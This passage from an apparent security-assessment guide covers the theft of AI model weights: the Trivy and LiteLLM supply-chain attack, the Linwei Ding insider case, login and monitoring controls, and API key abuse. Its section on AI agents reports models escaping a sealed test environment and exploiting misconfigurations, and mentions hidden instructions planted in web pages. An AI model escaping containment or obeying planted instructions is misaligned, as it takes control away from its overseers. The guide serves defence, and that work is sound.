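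| Protected release rules | A screenshot of the settings | Have an owner's account try to switch off a rule without warning the security staff | The change needs a second person, or staff reverse it before a release can go out |
| Human approval | The log has two names for each release | Give a tester copies of two engineers' tokens and a harmless marked build to release | The build stops at the approval step |
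| Signed builds and models | Published files have signatures | Offer production an unsigned build and a model with one altered byte | Production loads neither |
| Provenance | Records exist, or the supplier states a SLSA level | Offer production a signed build from a lookalike repository and another from an unreviewed change | Production refuses both |
| Protected logs | Logging is on | Have an owner delete the records of one build | A complete copy survives, and staff ask about the deletion within a time limit fixed beforehand |

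Running the planted-credential test on a sample of jobs can miss one that has access, and a thief needs only one. If an organisation has 300 build jobs and 60 chosen at random all fail to reach the decoy, as many as 13 of the others could still have access, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It is safer to test every job on the permission list of the storage system that holds the weights, including jobs that have access only through group membership.

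## Outside software, model files and suppliers

Even a well-guarded build pipeline assembles programs mostly from code that other people wrote. An engineer who installs one *package*, a ready-made piece of software, usually gets dozens more that it relies on, directly or indirectly. An AI organisation also runs outside security scanners, downloads other people's models and datasets, and runs its own models on *inference servers*, often open-source programs that load the weights and answer requests. It rents machines from cloud companies and pays data-labelling firms to write and grade training examples. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sorts these dependencies into data, models, applications and infrastructure.

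A software package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so if a job can read the model weights, every package it loads can too.

### The scanner that opened LiteLLM

In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP used one outside tool to reach the users of another. The group began with Trivy, a tool that searches software for known flaws. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had replaced stolen credentials piecemeal, and the attackers still had a way in. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the real scan still ran, so users saw the output they expected.

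LiteLLM's build machines installed Trivy without specifying a version, so they got the newest one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two other causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held the permanent credentials for publishing releases, so Trivy could read credentials that a scanner doesn't need.

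The attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second 13 minutes later. The first ran its malware only in programs that used LiteLLM's proxy server. The second ran whenever Python started, including during installation, so it also affected people who had installed LiteLLM through another package without knowing it. A researcher at the forecasting company FutureSearch noticed it because a bug made it launch copies of itself until machines stopped responding. The Linux news site LWN reports that bots then buried the public warnings under hundreds of spam comments.

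LiteLLM says the bad versions were up for about 40 minutes, but it tells users to suspect anything installed up to 16:00 that day. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the time at 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads. The Python Package Index's incident report on LiteLLM gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. An organisation checking whether it was hit should cover the longest of these periods, since searching a few extra hours of logs takes little effort.

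### Where the figure of 2,500 organisations comes from

In August the security company CloudSEK (2026) reported that the attack had potentially exposed more than 2,500 companies. It reached this figure by obtaining roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured and working out whose machine each file came from.

CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the best clues to a file's owner are the name of the build machine and the email domains of the people who submitted code. A match is labelled "high confidence" only if the organisation's own domain appears in the file, while a match based on the name of a code repository is rated "medium" at most. Two separate checks assign an owner, and CloudSEK withholds the record if they disagree. A high-confidence match therefore means that the file very probably came from that organisation's systems, not that anyone used the credentials in it.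 CloudSEK's report describes the 434,000 as build pipelines, but the company told The Hacker News that they are captured files and transfers.

InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a separate analysis by the security company Hudson Rock, which traced 118,829 of its 433,909 files to 2,488 company domains. The two firms' file counts are so close that they probably had the same archive. Their agreement therefore supports the matching of files to companies but adds little about how much the attackers took in total. Hudson Rock also found many files full of working secrets with nothing to identify the owner, which would make 2,500 an undercount.

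The attribution to LiteLLM is a bigger problem. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined 2,188 organisation records from the data and found that 2,085 (95 per cent) showed theft before 24 March, when the bad LiteLLM versions did not yet exist. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. LiteLLM alone could therefore explain the exposure of at most 103 of these organisations. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* now has an update pointing to Trivy.

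The LiteLLM stage may still have been large. The malware in the two tools sent stolen data to different addresses, so the archive may contain more from one tool than from the other. Tens of thousands of downloads in under an hour are hard to reconcile with a count of 103 organisations, although a single company's build machines can account for hundreds of downloads.

SOCRadar found Amazon cloud keys in the records of 321 organisations, about one in seven, and OpenAI keys in 157. Few organisations have confirmed harm. Among those that have, The Hacker News lists the security company Checkmarx, whose stolen credentials let the attackers publish more malicious software, and the European Commission, which lost about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a cloud account.

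### Pinned versions, with and without checksums

*Pinning* a dependency means naming the exact version to install. During the attack on LiteLLM, anyone who ran the ordinary install command without a version number got the malware. Customers who ran the official Docker image did not, which LiteLLM attributes to the image's pinned dependencies.

This comparison is much better evidence than the insurance ratios, even though customers chose how to install rather than being randomly assigned. An installer told to fetch version 1.82.6 doesn't fetch 1.82.7, so the same command would have given careful and careless customers the same result. Pinning was uncommon. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them would have accepted a malicious version.

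However, a version number is only a label, which attackers can redirect to different code. In the Trivy attack, they redirected the labels of old versions too, so an organisation that had pinned one of them still received the malware. Aqua Security warns that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered labels, and advises pinning the code's full fingerprint rather than a version number.

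Python packages had a similar gap. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing credential could add a new file to a years-old release. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), the Python Package Index said it now refuses new files on releases older than 14 days and knew of no case in which attackers had used the gap. Users can protect themselves with a *lock file*, which records a checksum (a fingerprint of the file) for every package, including the ones that other packages pull in. An assessor should open the lock file and check that it contains checksums, because a list of only names and version numbers may look like a lock file but would not have revealed a swapped file.

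Checksums don't show whether the pinned version was clean. They also keep old flaws in place until somebody updates the file, which is a drawback because quick patching is among the better-supported safeguards.

### What the other controls would have done

The March attack got through two doors: Trivy entered LiteLLM's build, and LiteLLM then entered its users' machines.

| Control | Trivy entering LiteLLM's build | LiteLLM entering users' machines |
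|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with checksums | Blocked | Blocked |
| Three-day wait before new releases | Blocked, if it covered Linux packages | Blocked |
| Internal mirror | Blocked only if the mirror held back new releases | The same |
| Inventory of components | Not blocked, but staff could have replaced the publishing credential sooner | Not blocked, but a faster search |
| Build machines cut off from the internet | Malware runs, but the credential probably stays inside | The same for build machines; no help on laptops |
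| Safe model file formats | No effect | No effect |
| Supplier access limits | No effect | Less for the thief to take from each supplier |

A *waiting period* makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. The Python Package Index suggests three days as an example, which would also have blocked the October release, since it was up for under two hours. The rule has to cover every source of software. LiteLLM got Trivy through Linux's package manager, so a setting in Python's installer would not have helped. Moved labels can also get around the rule. The Trivy attackers copied the original dates onto their altered code, so a tool that judged age by those dates would have treated the code as several years old.

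Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware in time. In March, the malware was found because of a bug in it, and stealthier malware might have gone unnoticed for a week. If every organisation waited three days, fewer people would run new releases and notice such problems, although security firms would still scan new packages. An assessor can reasonably treat the wait as good protection against easily noticed criminal campaigns but weak protection against a patient state attacker.

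Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period. According to the Python Package Index, two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. The assessor should ask who decides that a release is urgent, and review the last ten exceptions.

An *internal mirror* is the organisation's own store of approved packages, and build machines install only from there. A mirror that copies whatever appears on the public index would have passed on the malware within minutes, and could have kept serving it after the public index removed it. It is safer to add new code only after a security review, as Aqua Security does with its commercial version of Trivy. That version lags behind the open-source one, and the malicious release never reached it. The commercial product also has separate build systems and credentials, so the delay was not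 its only protection.

Restricting build machines' internet access is meant to stop malware from sending out stolen secrets. A list of approved destinations would have blocked the Trivy malware from reaching the attackers' own servers. But as a fallback, the malware could use a stolen GitHub credential to create a public repository in the victim's own account and upload the secrets there. Most companies' build machines have to reach GitHub, so the list would allow this. The organisation also needs to keep credentials that can create repositories off those machines, and to run the scanner separately from the publishing job.

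### Model files and inference servers

A downloaded model can carry malware too. Many older model files use pickle, Python's general format for saving data, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. Loading one on a machine with access to the weights can therefore run a stranger's code there. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of their layout.

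Banning pickle leaves some gaps. Some published models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it, and flaws in the loader can let an attacker in through even a plain file of numbers. File names are also a poor guide, because many PyTorch models end in ".pth", as did the Python start-up file that carried the second LiteLLM payload. The organisation should convert outside models to a safe format on a machine with no credentials or network connection, and let only the converted files into its research systems. To test this, the assessor offers the research cluster a harmless model file that writes a line to a log when opened. The cluster should refuse the file, and the log should stay empty.

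Safe file formats don't make a model trustworthy. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone can fine-tune a public model on poisoned data, or alter a few weights, in ways that are hard to detect. Such tampering mainly threatens the model's behaviour, but it also creates a theft risk if the organisation lets the model read confidential files or use tools.

Assessors should scrutinise inference servers more closely than almost any other outside software, because these servers hold the readable weights in memory and accept text from outside users. A flaw that lets a request run code on the server could let an attacker copy the weights. Pinning has a drawback here, since a pinned server keeps its known flaws until someone updates the version. Assessors should compare the running versions with published flaws and measure how many days the last serious fix took to reach every server. A tester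 with an ordinary staff laptop should also try to connect to the servers' internal ports, which are often less protected than the public endpoint.

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests a defence that doesn't require knowing the flaw. Engineers record which operations the software performs in normal use, and an alarm goes off when it does something else, such as opening a network connection. Each update changes what is normal, so the organisation has to redo the record every time, or staff will get false alarms and learn to ignore them.

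### Suppliers

Mercor, valued at $10 billion, recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The malicious LiteLLM versions hit Mercor in March. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data, according to SecurityWeek.

The AI companies were concerned about their training know-how, because a labelling firm sees what its customers want their models to learn and how they grade the answers. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. It is still unclear from these accounts whether the thieves got anything that would help a rival train a model. Suspending work does not protect what a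 supplier already holds, so the useful limits are the ones set before the work starts.

An assessor can ask for a list of everything each supplier can see or has kept, then log in with a supplier's account and try to open another project. The account should give access only to the current task. The organisation should also be able to show that finished projects were deleted and say how soon the contract requires the supplier to report a breach. If an important supplier agrees, placing a canary document in its project folder directly tests who would notice a theft.

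### Three exercises

In a **planted package** test, the assessor prepares three harmless packages that only record that they ran: a new release that is only hours old, a package with the same name and version number as an approved one but different contents, and a package missing from the approved list. Testers try to install all three on a build machine, a researcher's laptop and the training cluster. Every attempt should fail and leave a record that staff look at. The controls are most likely to fail on laptops and research clusters, because researchers often install what they like there.

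**Finding a named version.** The assessor picks a package version and asks for every machine that runs it or ran it in the past month. Before the exercise, a colleague installs it on 20 assorted machines without telling staff. If staff find 17 of the 20, along with 340 other copies, the real number of other copies is probably nearer 400, assuming the planted machines are typical. The assessor also notes how long the search takes and what staff do about machines they can't check. LiteLLM published a volunteer's script for searching GitHub build records that treats a job with a missing or unreadable log as clean. By default, the script also stops searching at 12:44 UTC, more than three hours before the end of the period that LiteLLM considers suspect, so a company that ran it unchanged could have wrongly reported "no matches" in good faith.

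**Replacing every exposed credential.** The assessor names one build machine and tells staff to treat it as compromised. Staff list every credential the machine could read, including those in memory and in configuration files, and replace them all. The assessor measures the time until the last old credential stops working, and checks this by trying each one. The assessor should make a separate list before the test, because the most interesting result is which credentials staff forgot to list.

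Aqua Security published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, more than three days before the attackers uploaded the bad LiteLLM versions. If the build ran the bad scanner on the 19th, as seems likely, replacing the publishing credential promptly would have closed that route into LiteLLM. The October thieves began trying stolen cloud credentials after about four and a half hours, so that is a sensible upper limit for replacing any credential that leads to the weights. For other credentials, a day is more realistic. Credentials that nobody replaces stay useful for much longer. In July the FBI was still warning that criminals were likely to use the ones stolen in March.

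## Staff, contractors and AI agents with inside access

It is useful to define an *insider* as any person or AI agent that can reach a protected asset through access granted by the organisation or one of its partners. A staff directory would miss many of them. Insiders include researchers who work with the weights, contractors who maintain the storage system, help-desk workers who can reset a researcher's login, cloud company technicians who can open the machines, and AI agents that run under an engineer's account. Replacing an exposed credential shuts out a thief who copied it, but it doesn't stop an insider from misusing a valid one.

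### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"

Whether a company is keeping its security promises can depend on how it defines an insider. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, including organised criminals, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The promise did not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines by their access to systems that process the weights.

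*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* counts staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's models, as outsiders against whom Anthropic has promised to protect those models. The post estimates that classing them as sophisticated insiders instead would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while the author and others who had read the policy had assumed 50 to 100.

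An Anthropic employee replied publicly that they had taken the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that they did not think thousands of partners' staff had such access. The employee asked around but could not explain why the policy used broader wording. On this narrower reading, Anthropic's promise includes protection against a cloud technician who can touch the machines but has no authorised access to the weights. The employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but the employee did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

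Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which is meant to keep even the most senior Amazon staff out of customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The post's author answered that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could still read the weights. Both could be right, because a system can block every administrator's login and still be vulnerable to someone who takes the machine apart. By the end, both sides agreed that the promise covered technicians without authorised access, but disagreed about whether the defences would stop them.

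The risk of theft depends heavily on the size of the exempt group. If one in a thousand people with this kind of access steals the weights each year, or loses control of an account to someone who does, the chance of at least one theft a year is about 7 per cent with 75 such people and about 92 per cent with 2,500. The exemption also weakens the promise about outsiders, since a criminal gang can take over an exempt insider's account.

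### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. His case is the best-documented theft of AI know-how by an insider, largely because The Wire China reported the trial evidence.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded confidential files to a personal account, starting with 129 on one day | Logged the uploads but did not notice them |
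| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up | |
| November 2023 | Pitched his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to investors in Beijing | |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files | Noticed 66 files, some with information about colleagues |
| 8 December | Told an investigator that he wasn't leaving, and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies | Closed the case |
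| 26 December | Resigned | |
| About 28 December | Tried to open many internal documents | Received an outside tip about the Beijing pitch and suspended his access within an hour |
| 6 January 2024 | Was due to fly to Beijing the next day | Had referred the case to the FBI, which searched his home |

He took files describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, rather than model weights. The first charges, in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, involved more than 500 files. A Justice Department announcement of new charges in February 2025 raised that to more than 1,000. At trial the total was more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. At an assumed 100 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second egress limit in under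 20 minutes.

Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal pages into the note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. Google's detection software recognised confidential material partly by labels such as the author and the original folder, and pasting removed those labels. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* lists the company's controls, which included device checks, two-factor login, logs of file transfers and limits on who could open sensitive documents. An assessor who asked only whether these controls existed would have passed Google on all of them.

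The December investigation is the more worrying failure. Google already had an alert, a suspect and logs of everything he had uploaded over the previous year and a half, but the investigator accepted a signed promise about the 66 files and closed the case. Searching the older logs would probably have revealed the rest, since Google found hundreds of uploads when it searched them after the tip. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant. A thief who had not advertised Google's technology on stage might well not have been caught.

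Ding's lawyers said the files were notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed them to anyone, and a defence expert found it very implausible that someone could rebuild the system from them. The dispute matters for judging the crime and the size of the loss, but much less for assessing Google's controls, because the files left the company either way.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered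 him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the start-up programme that funded it and three related firms. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). A sentence of under a year probably deters few people who expect to found a valuable company, so an assessor shouldn't give much credit for the threat of prosecution.

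### Fewer people, for less time

*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access that the job requires. Time-limited access also expires after a set period. Suppose an engineer needs to work directly with the weights for eight hours, twice a month. With permanent access, a thief who steals the engineer's login can use it at any hour. If access opens only for those sessions, it is open about 2 per cent of the time. This protection is lost if the thief can use the stolen login to open a new session automatically, so someone else has to approve each request.

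The approval also makes the two-person rule useful against a dishonest employee, who now needs an accomplice and has to risk asking for help. In an invented example, each colleague the thief approaches has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing and a 50 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise says nothing. The thief then has about a 9 per cent chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports the attempt (0.05 ÷ 0.55). The rule protects much less where staff don't know whom to tell or expect trouble for reporting a friend. An assessor can ask a sample of approvers what they would do if approached and how they would report it.

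Waiting for approval takes up little staff time if approvers are available. If those 200 engineers wait half an hour for each session, the company loses 2,400 hours a year, somewhat more than one person's working year. Waiting until morning for an approver in another time zone is much worse, and delays like that lead staff to ask for permanent exceptions.

Limiting standing access takes engineering time to set up. Anthropic says that from early April 2026 it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. This was part of a wider effort for which it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If they all stayed for two and a half months, that is about 31 engineer-years. The company has not published how many accounts still have standing access, so outsiders can't tell how far the cuts went.

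### Logins that resist phishing

Outsiders often get inside access by tricking someone into giving up a login. A one-time code on a phone is a weak defence against a good fake login page, because the victim types in the code and the thief immediately enters it on the real site. A hardware security key, a small device that the user touches to log in, closes this route:

1. The site sends the key a random challenge.
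2. The browser adds the address of the site that it is really visiting.
3. The key signs both with a secret that never leaves the device.

A signature for the fake address doesn't work on the real site, even if the user notices nothing wrong.

The evidence for security keys is unusually good. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring keys for its more than 85,000 employees. That counts only takeovers that Google knew about. A 2019 study by Google and two American universities looked at ordinary users' accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones, while nobody who relied solely on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. People who choose keys are probably more careful than average, so the study probably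 overstates the keys' benefit somewhat.

In a 2022 attack on the internet company Cloudflare, three employees typed their passwords into a fake page, but the attackers still couldn't log in because the company required physical security keys. Carefulness can't explain this result, because the staff had already made the mistake. Marsh's figure for phishing-resistant login, a 9 per cent lower likelihood of a breach, looks small by comparison, but it covers breaches of every kind, including many that don't involve phishing.

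Security keys don't stop an insider who uses their own. They also don't protect the token that a site issues after login, and the LiteLLM attacker used such a token to get past two-factor authentication. A thief may also be able to persuade the help desk to replace a "lost" key. With a senior manager's consent, the assessor should phone the help desk posing as a researcher who has lost a key, and note what proof of identity the staff ask for. The assessor should also get a list of every account that still accepts a weaker login method as a fallback. If a company requires keys for all staff but still allows account recovery by text message, its protection is closer to that of text messages.

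### Monitoring and its cost to privacy

Google's systems recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, according to the trial evidence, and its tool for monitoring uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. If that tool wrongly flagged one harmless event in 10,000, staff would have about 600 false alarms a day to investigate. Daily totals per person are easier to act on. Uploading 129 files to a personal account in one day is unusual whatever the files contain, and an alarm based on the total works even if someone has removed the files' labels. Blocking personal accounts on laptops that can open research documents is simpler, though some staff will find it annoying.

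Counting files also intrudes less than reading them. Ding kept private notes, including a summary of a self-help book, in the same app as his work notes, so software that searched the app for chip designs would have read them too. An organisation can record how many files employees move and where the files go, hide the employee's name until an alarm goes off, and require a second person to agree before an investigator opens an individual's records. The monitoring logs are also worth stealing, because they show who has access to what. The assessor should ask for a list of people who looked up a colleague's activity in the past year, and why they did so.

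While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge at a Google building in California, and nobody compared the badge records with the internet address of his laptop. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for each other after Google told staff to return to the office in 2023, so an alarm for such mismatches would mostly have caught people avoiding the office. It would be more useful if it covered only staff with access to the most sensitive material, and only mismatches between countries.

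Outsiders can judge little about insider protections from public statements such as OpenAI's. OpenAI says it runs an insider-risk programme, and Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company has taken steps to improve access controls, audit records and monitoring. Neither source gives the number of staff covered, alarms investigated or test thefts caught.

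### Dividing up know-how

Compartmentalisation limits what a single insider can take, including by memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their levels for know-how around it. From level 2 upwards, the levels progressively reduce how many places hold an insight and how many people know all of it.

Research suffers when people can't see each other's work, because teams may repeat each other's failed experiments and ideas often come from combining results nobody expected to be related. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that levels 1 and 2 add little burden and that level 3, with formal data classification and an insider-threat programme, probably still fits an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 would restrict researchers' travel and communication and are likely to change how the organisation works. Protecting research information conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights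 does, because most researchers can work without reading the weight files but few can work without talking to colleagues.

An assessor can test an organisation's information compartments by trying to get past them. The organisation lists its 20 most valuable insights and where it believes each is recorded. A tester with an ordinary researcher's account then has a week to find as many as possible through internal search, shared documents and chat. If the tester finds 14 of the 20, the compartments do little to restrict access in practice. The organisation should also report how long a researcher with a good reason waits for access to another compartment. If the wait is weeks, staff will get around the limits by sharing the information informally.

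### Hiring and leaving

Google hired Ding in 2019, and he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, so a background check at hiring would not have found this contact. Vetting has to continue for people with sensitive access, and declarations of outside work help only if somebody checks a few of them. The day after the Beijing event, its organisers published a profile that named Ding and his work at Google. Occasional checks on staff with the most sensitive access, using only public information, might have found the profile a month before the tip arrived.

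Vetting can also easily turn into suspicion of people because of where they were born. According to The Wire China, the US government ended its China Initiative in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin and criticism from rights groups. Using nationality as a warning sign would single out many loyal employees and miss thieves of other origins. Conduct such as undeclared jobs, unexplained requests for access and large uploads is better evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for government-standard vetting at levels 4 and 5, and some measures at those levels may need government help.

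When someone with access to weights or key know-how resigns, the review of their uploads should go back to the day they got that access, which means keeping the upload logs for that long. Ding's last upload in the original charges was on 2 May 2023, nearly eight months before he gave notice. A review of the last 90 days, which many organisations would find sensible, would have covered only the files he uploaded in December.

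Google also suspended Ding's network access about half a day before it locked his laptop. In between, he came to the office on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files. Google still had its own logs, but another employee might have used that time to copy files already on the machine. For the last 20 people to leave, including contractors, an assessor can record when their accounts, tokens and devices stopped working and when they lost access to chat groups and shared documents. Contractors need particular attention because their supplier often holds their end dates and nobody tells the people who manage accounts.

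### AI agents as accounts with privileges

Many AI agents that write code or run experiments use an engineer's login, so they can reach everything the engineer can. They work at all hours, in large numbers, and read text from strangers that may contain hidden instructions. Anthropic has said its internal use of autonomous agents had grown beyond what traditional access controls and monitoring were built for. The simplest remedy is to treat every agent as a separate insider, with its own account, a named human owner, short-lived credentials and access only to the files its task needs.

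An isolated environment needs a measured bypass rate like any other control, and the weights should be out of reach of an agent that gets past it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic then searched records of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no escapes in the tests run inside its isolation software, though models had exploited several misconfigurations without compromising outside systems. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

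On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents under training or evaluation take significant uninstructed actions that get round their operators' controls. According to a legal summary in The National Law Review, they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several bear directly on theft:

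- Give agents the least privilege that their task needs, on single-use machines where possible, and let them reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway.
- Watch the channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.
- Design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.
- Plant canaries, keep monitors and logs out of the agents' reach, and have red teams attack the monitors.
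- After an incident, revoke the credentials that the agent had accessed and verify containment before restarting.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want shutdown rules for when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, and want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes. They also ask developers to preserve the weights and checkpoints that an investigation needs. That is sensible, but each preserved checkpoint should then be listed in the inventory of copies with a deletion date.

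The agencies' definition leaves a gap for a checklist to fill. If an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't among the incidents the practices are meant to address. The weights are lost either way, so an assessor should test whether an agent's account can copy a decoy, regardless of why it might try.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the AI incident response practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but not identity, meaning the tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. The objection has some force, because the system that receives an agent's request keeps a record that the agent did not write. But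 it slightly overstates the gap, since the document refers to NIST's guidance on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The assessor should compare each agent's log with that of the storage system it used, and ask about every difference.

### Counting, tracing and staging a theft

The most informative number about inside access is how many people could copy the weights without anyone else's help. The assessor starts from the permissions on every system that holds or loads the weights, follows each group to its members, and asks of each person whether any route to a readable copy needs no second human being. Here is an invented result:

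| Who could copy the weights alone | Organisation's answer | Assessor's count |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers with read access | 35 | 52 |
| Administrators who could give themselves access | 0 | 9 |
| People who could change approved software alone | 0 | 6 |
| People who control an automated account or AI agent with read access | 0 | 31 |
| Cloud provider's staff | 0 | Unknown |

The count is up to 98, depending on how many people appear in more than one row, but the "unknown" entry may make the true figure higher. If the organisation claims to have a two-person rule, each of these people is an exception that it has to remove or justify. The assessor should ask a few of them to test their access on a decoy, because recorded permissions can show more or less access than people actually have.

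Tracing access grants shows whether access is likely to grow again. The assessor picks 60 permissions from the live systems and asks who requested each one, who approved it, for what work and until when. Picking from the request forms instead would miss every permission granted without one. If all 60 have a valid reason, probably fewer than about 5 per cent of all permissions lack one. A reason can expire, so the assessor should also check that the project still exists and the person still works on it.

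In the last check, a staff volunteer tries to remove decoy files, some imitating weights and others imitating research notes. A senior manager and the legal department approve the plan in writing, and the security staff are not told. The volunteer uses only their ordinary access. They first send a labelled document to a personal account, then the same text without labels, then a few pages a week for two months. The assessor records what staff noticed, how long they took, and what they did next.

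The test should include an earlier theft for the investigators to find. The volunteer removes 500 decoy pages without triggering an alarm and, some weeks later, sends ten pages in a way that should trigger one. If the investigators ask about the ten, accept an explanation and close the case, they have repeated Google's mistake of December 2023. If they search the earlier logs and find the 500, the monitoring is useful even though it missed the first removal. The volunteer carries a letter with a phone number to call to stop the exercise before anyone contacts the police, and the organisation afterwards deletes any record of suspicion from the volunteer's file.

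## The API: what a model's answers give away

Outsiders can learn from a model without inside access, because the organisation sends its answers to anyone who pays. Some break into other customers' accounts. Others try to calculate the model's parameters from the numbers that come with its answers, or train a rival model on the answers, which is called distillation. Careful engineering can largely prevent the break-ins and the calculation, but so far providers have only been able to make distillation harder.

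### Keys, customers and forgotten endpoints

An *API key* is a secret string that a customer's software sends with every request, and anyone who has it can use the model at the customer's expense. Attackers can steal keys through malicious packages, or find keys that were stored carelessly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a French-speaking criminal used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for secrets that developers had left in the code. Attackers in the same loose group also took a company's AI keys from its software suppliers, and used one of them for about three weeks.

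A stolen API key can be more useful to a distiller than a new account, because it comes with a real customer's record and payment arrangements. If a key allowed $10,000 of use a day and an answer cost 5 cents, three weeks would yield 4.2 million answers. To test for this, the assessor can set up a test customer, let it behave normally for a month, then have a tester in another country use its key at full speed and record how many answers the tester collects before somebody blocks the key. The assessor should also check whether customers can restrict a key to certain network addresses and a daily budget, and how many large customers use these limits.

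A server may also check that a key is valid but not that the requested item belongs to the key's owner. A customer can then get somebody else's file by changing an identifier in a request. Anthropic describes a group, apparently working for the Russian state, that found and used authorisation flaws in camera-streaming services to reach other people's live video.

At an AI company, the items at risk include stored conversations, uploaded training data and customers' fine-tuned models. The assessor can open two test accounts and use the first to create one of everything the API can store. The assessor then uses the second account's valid key to try to read, change and delete each item. With 30 kinds of item, that makes 90 attempts, and all of them should fail, including on older versions of the API that engineers may have forgotten to fix. Even one success is a serious finding, since an attacker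 could repeat it against every customer.

An *endpoint* is an address where an API accepts requests. Companies also run endpoints for their own staff and servers, and these may skip the customer checks, serve unreleased models or return more numbers than the public endpoints. The assessor can scan the company's address ranges from outside, compare whatever responds with the official list, and repeat the two-account test on any endpoint missing from the list.

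### What the scores reveal

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. It calculates the scores by multiplying its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by the weights of its last layer. The length of the hidden state is the model's *hidden width*.

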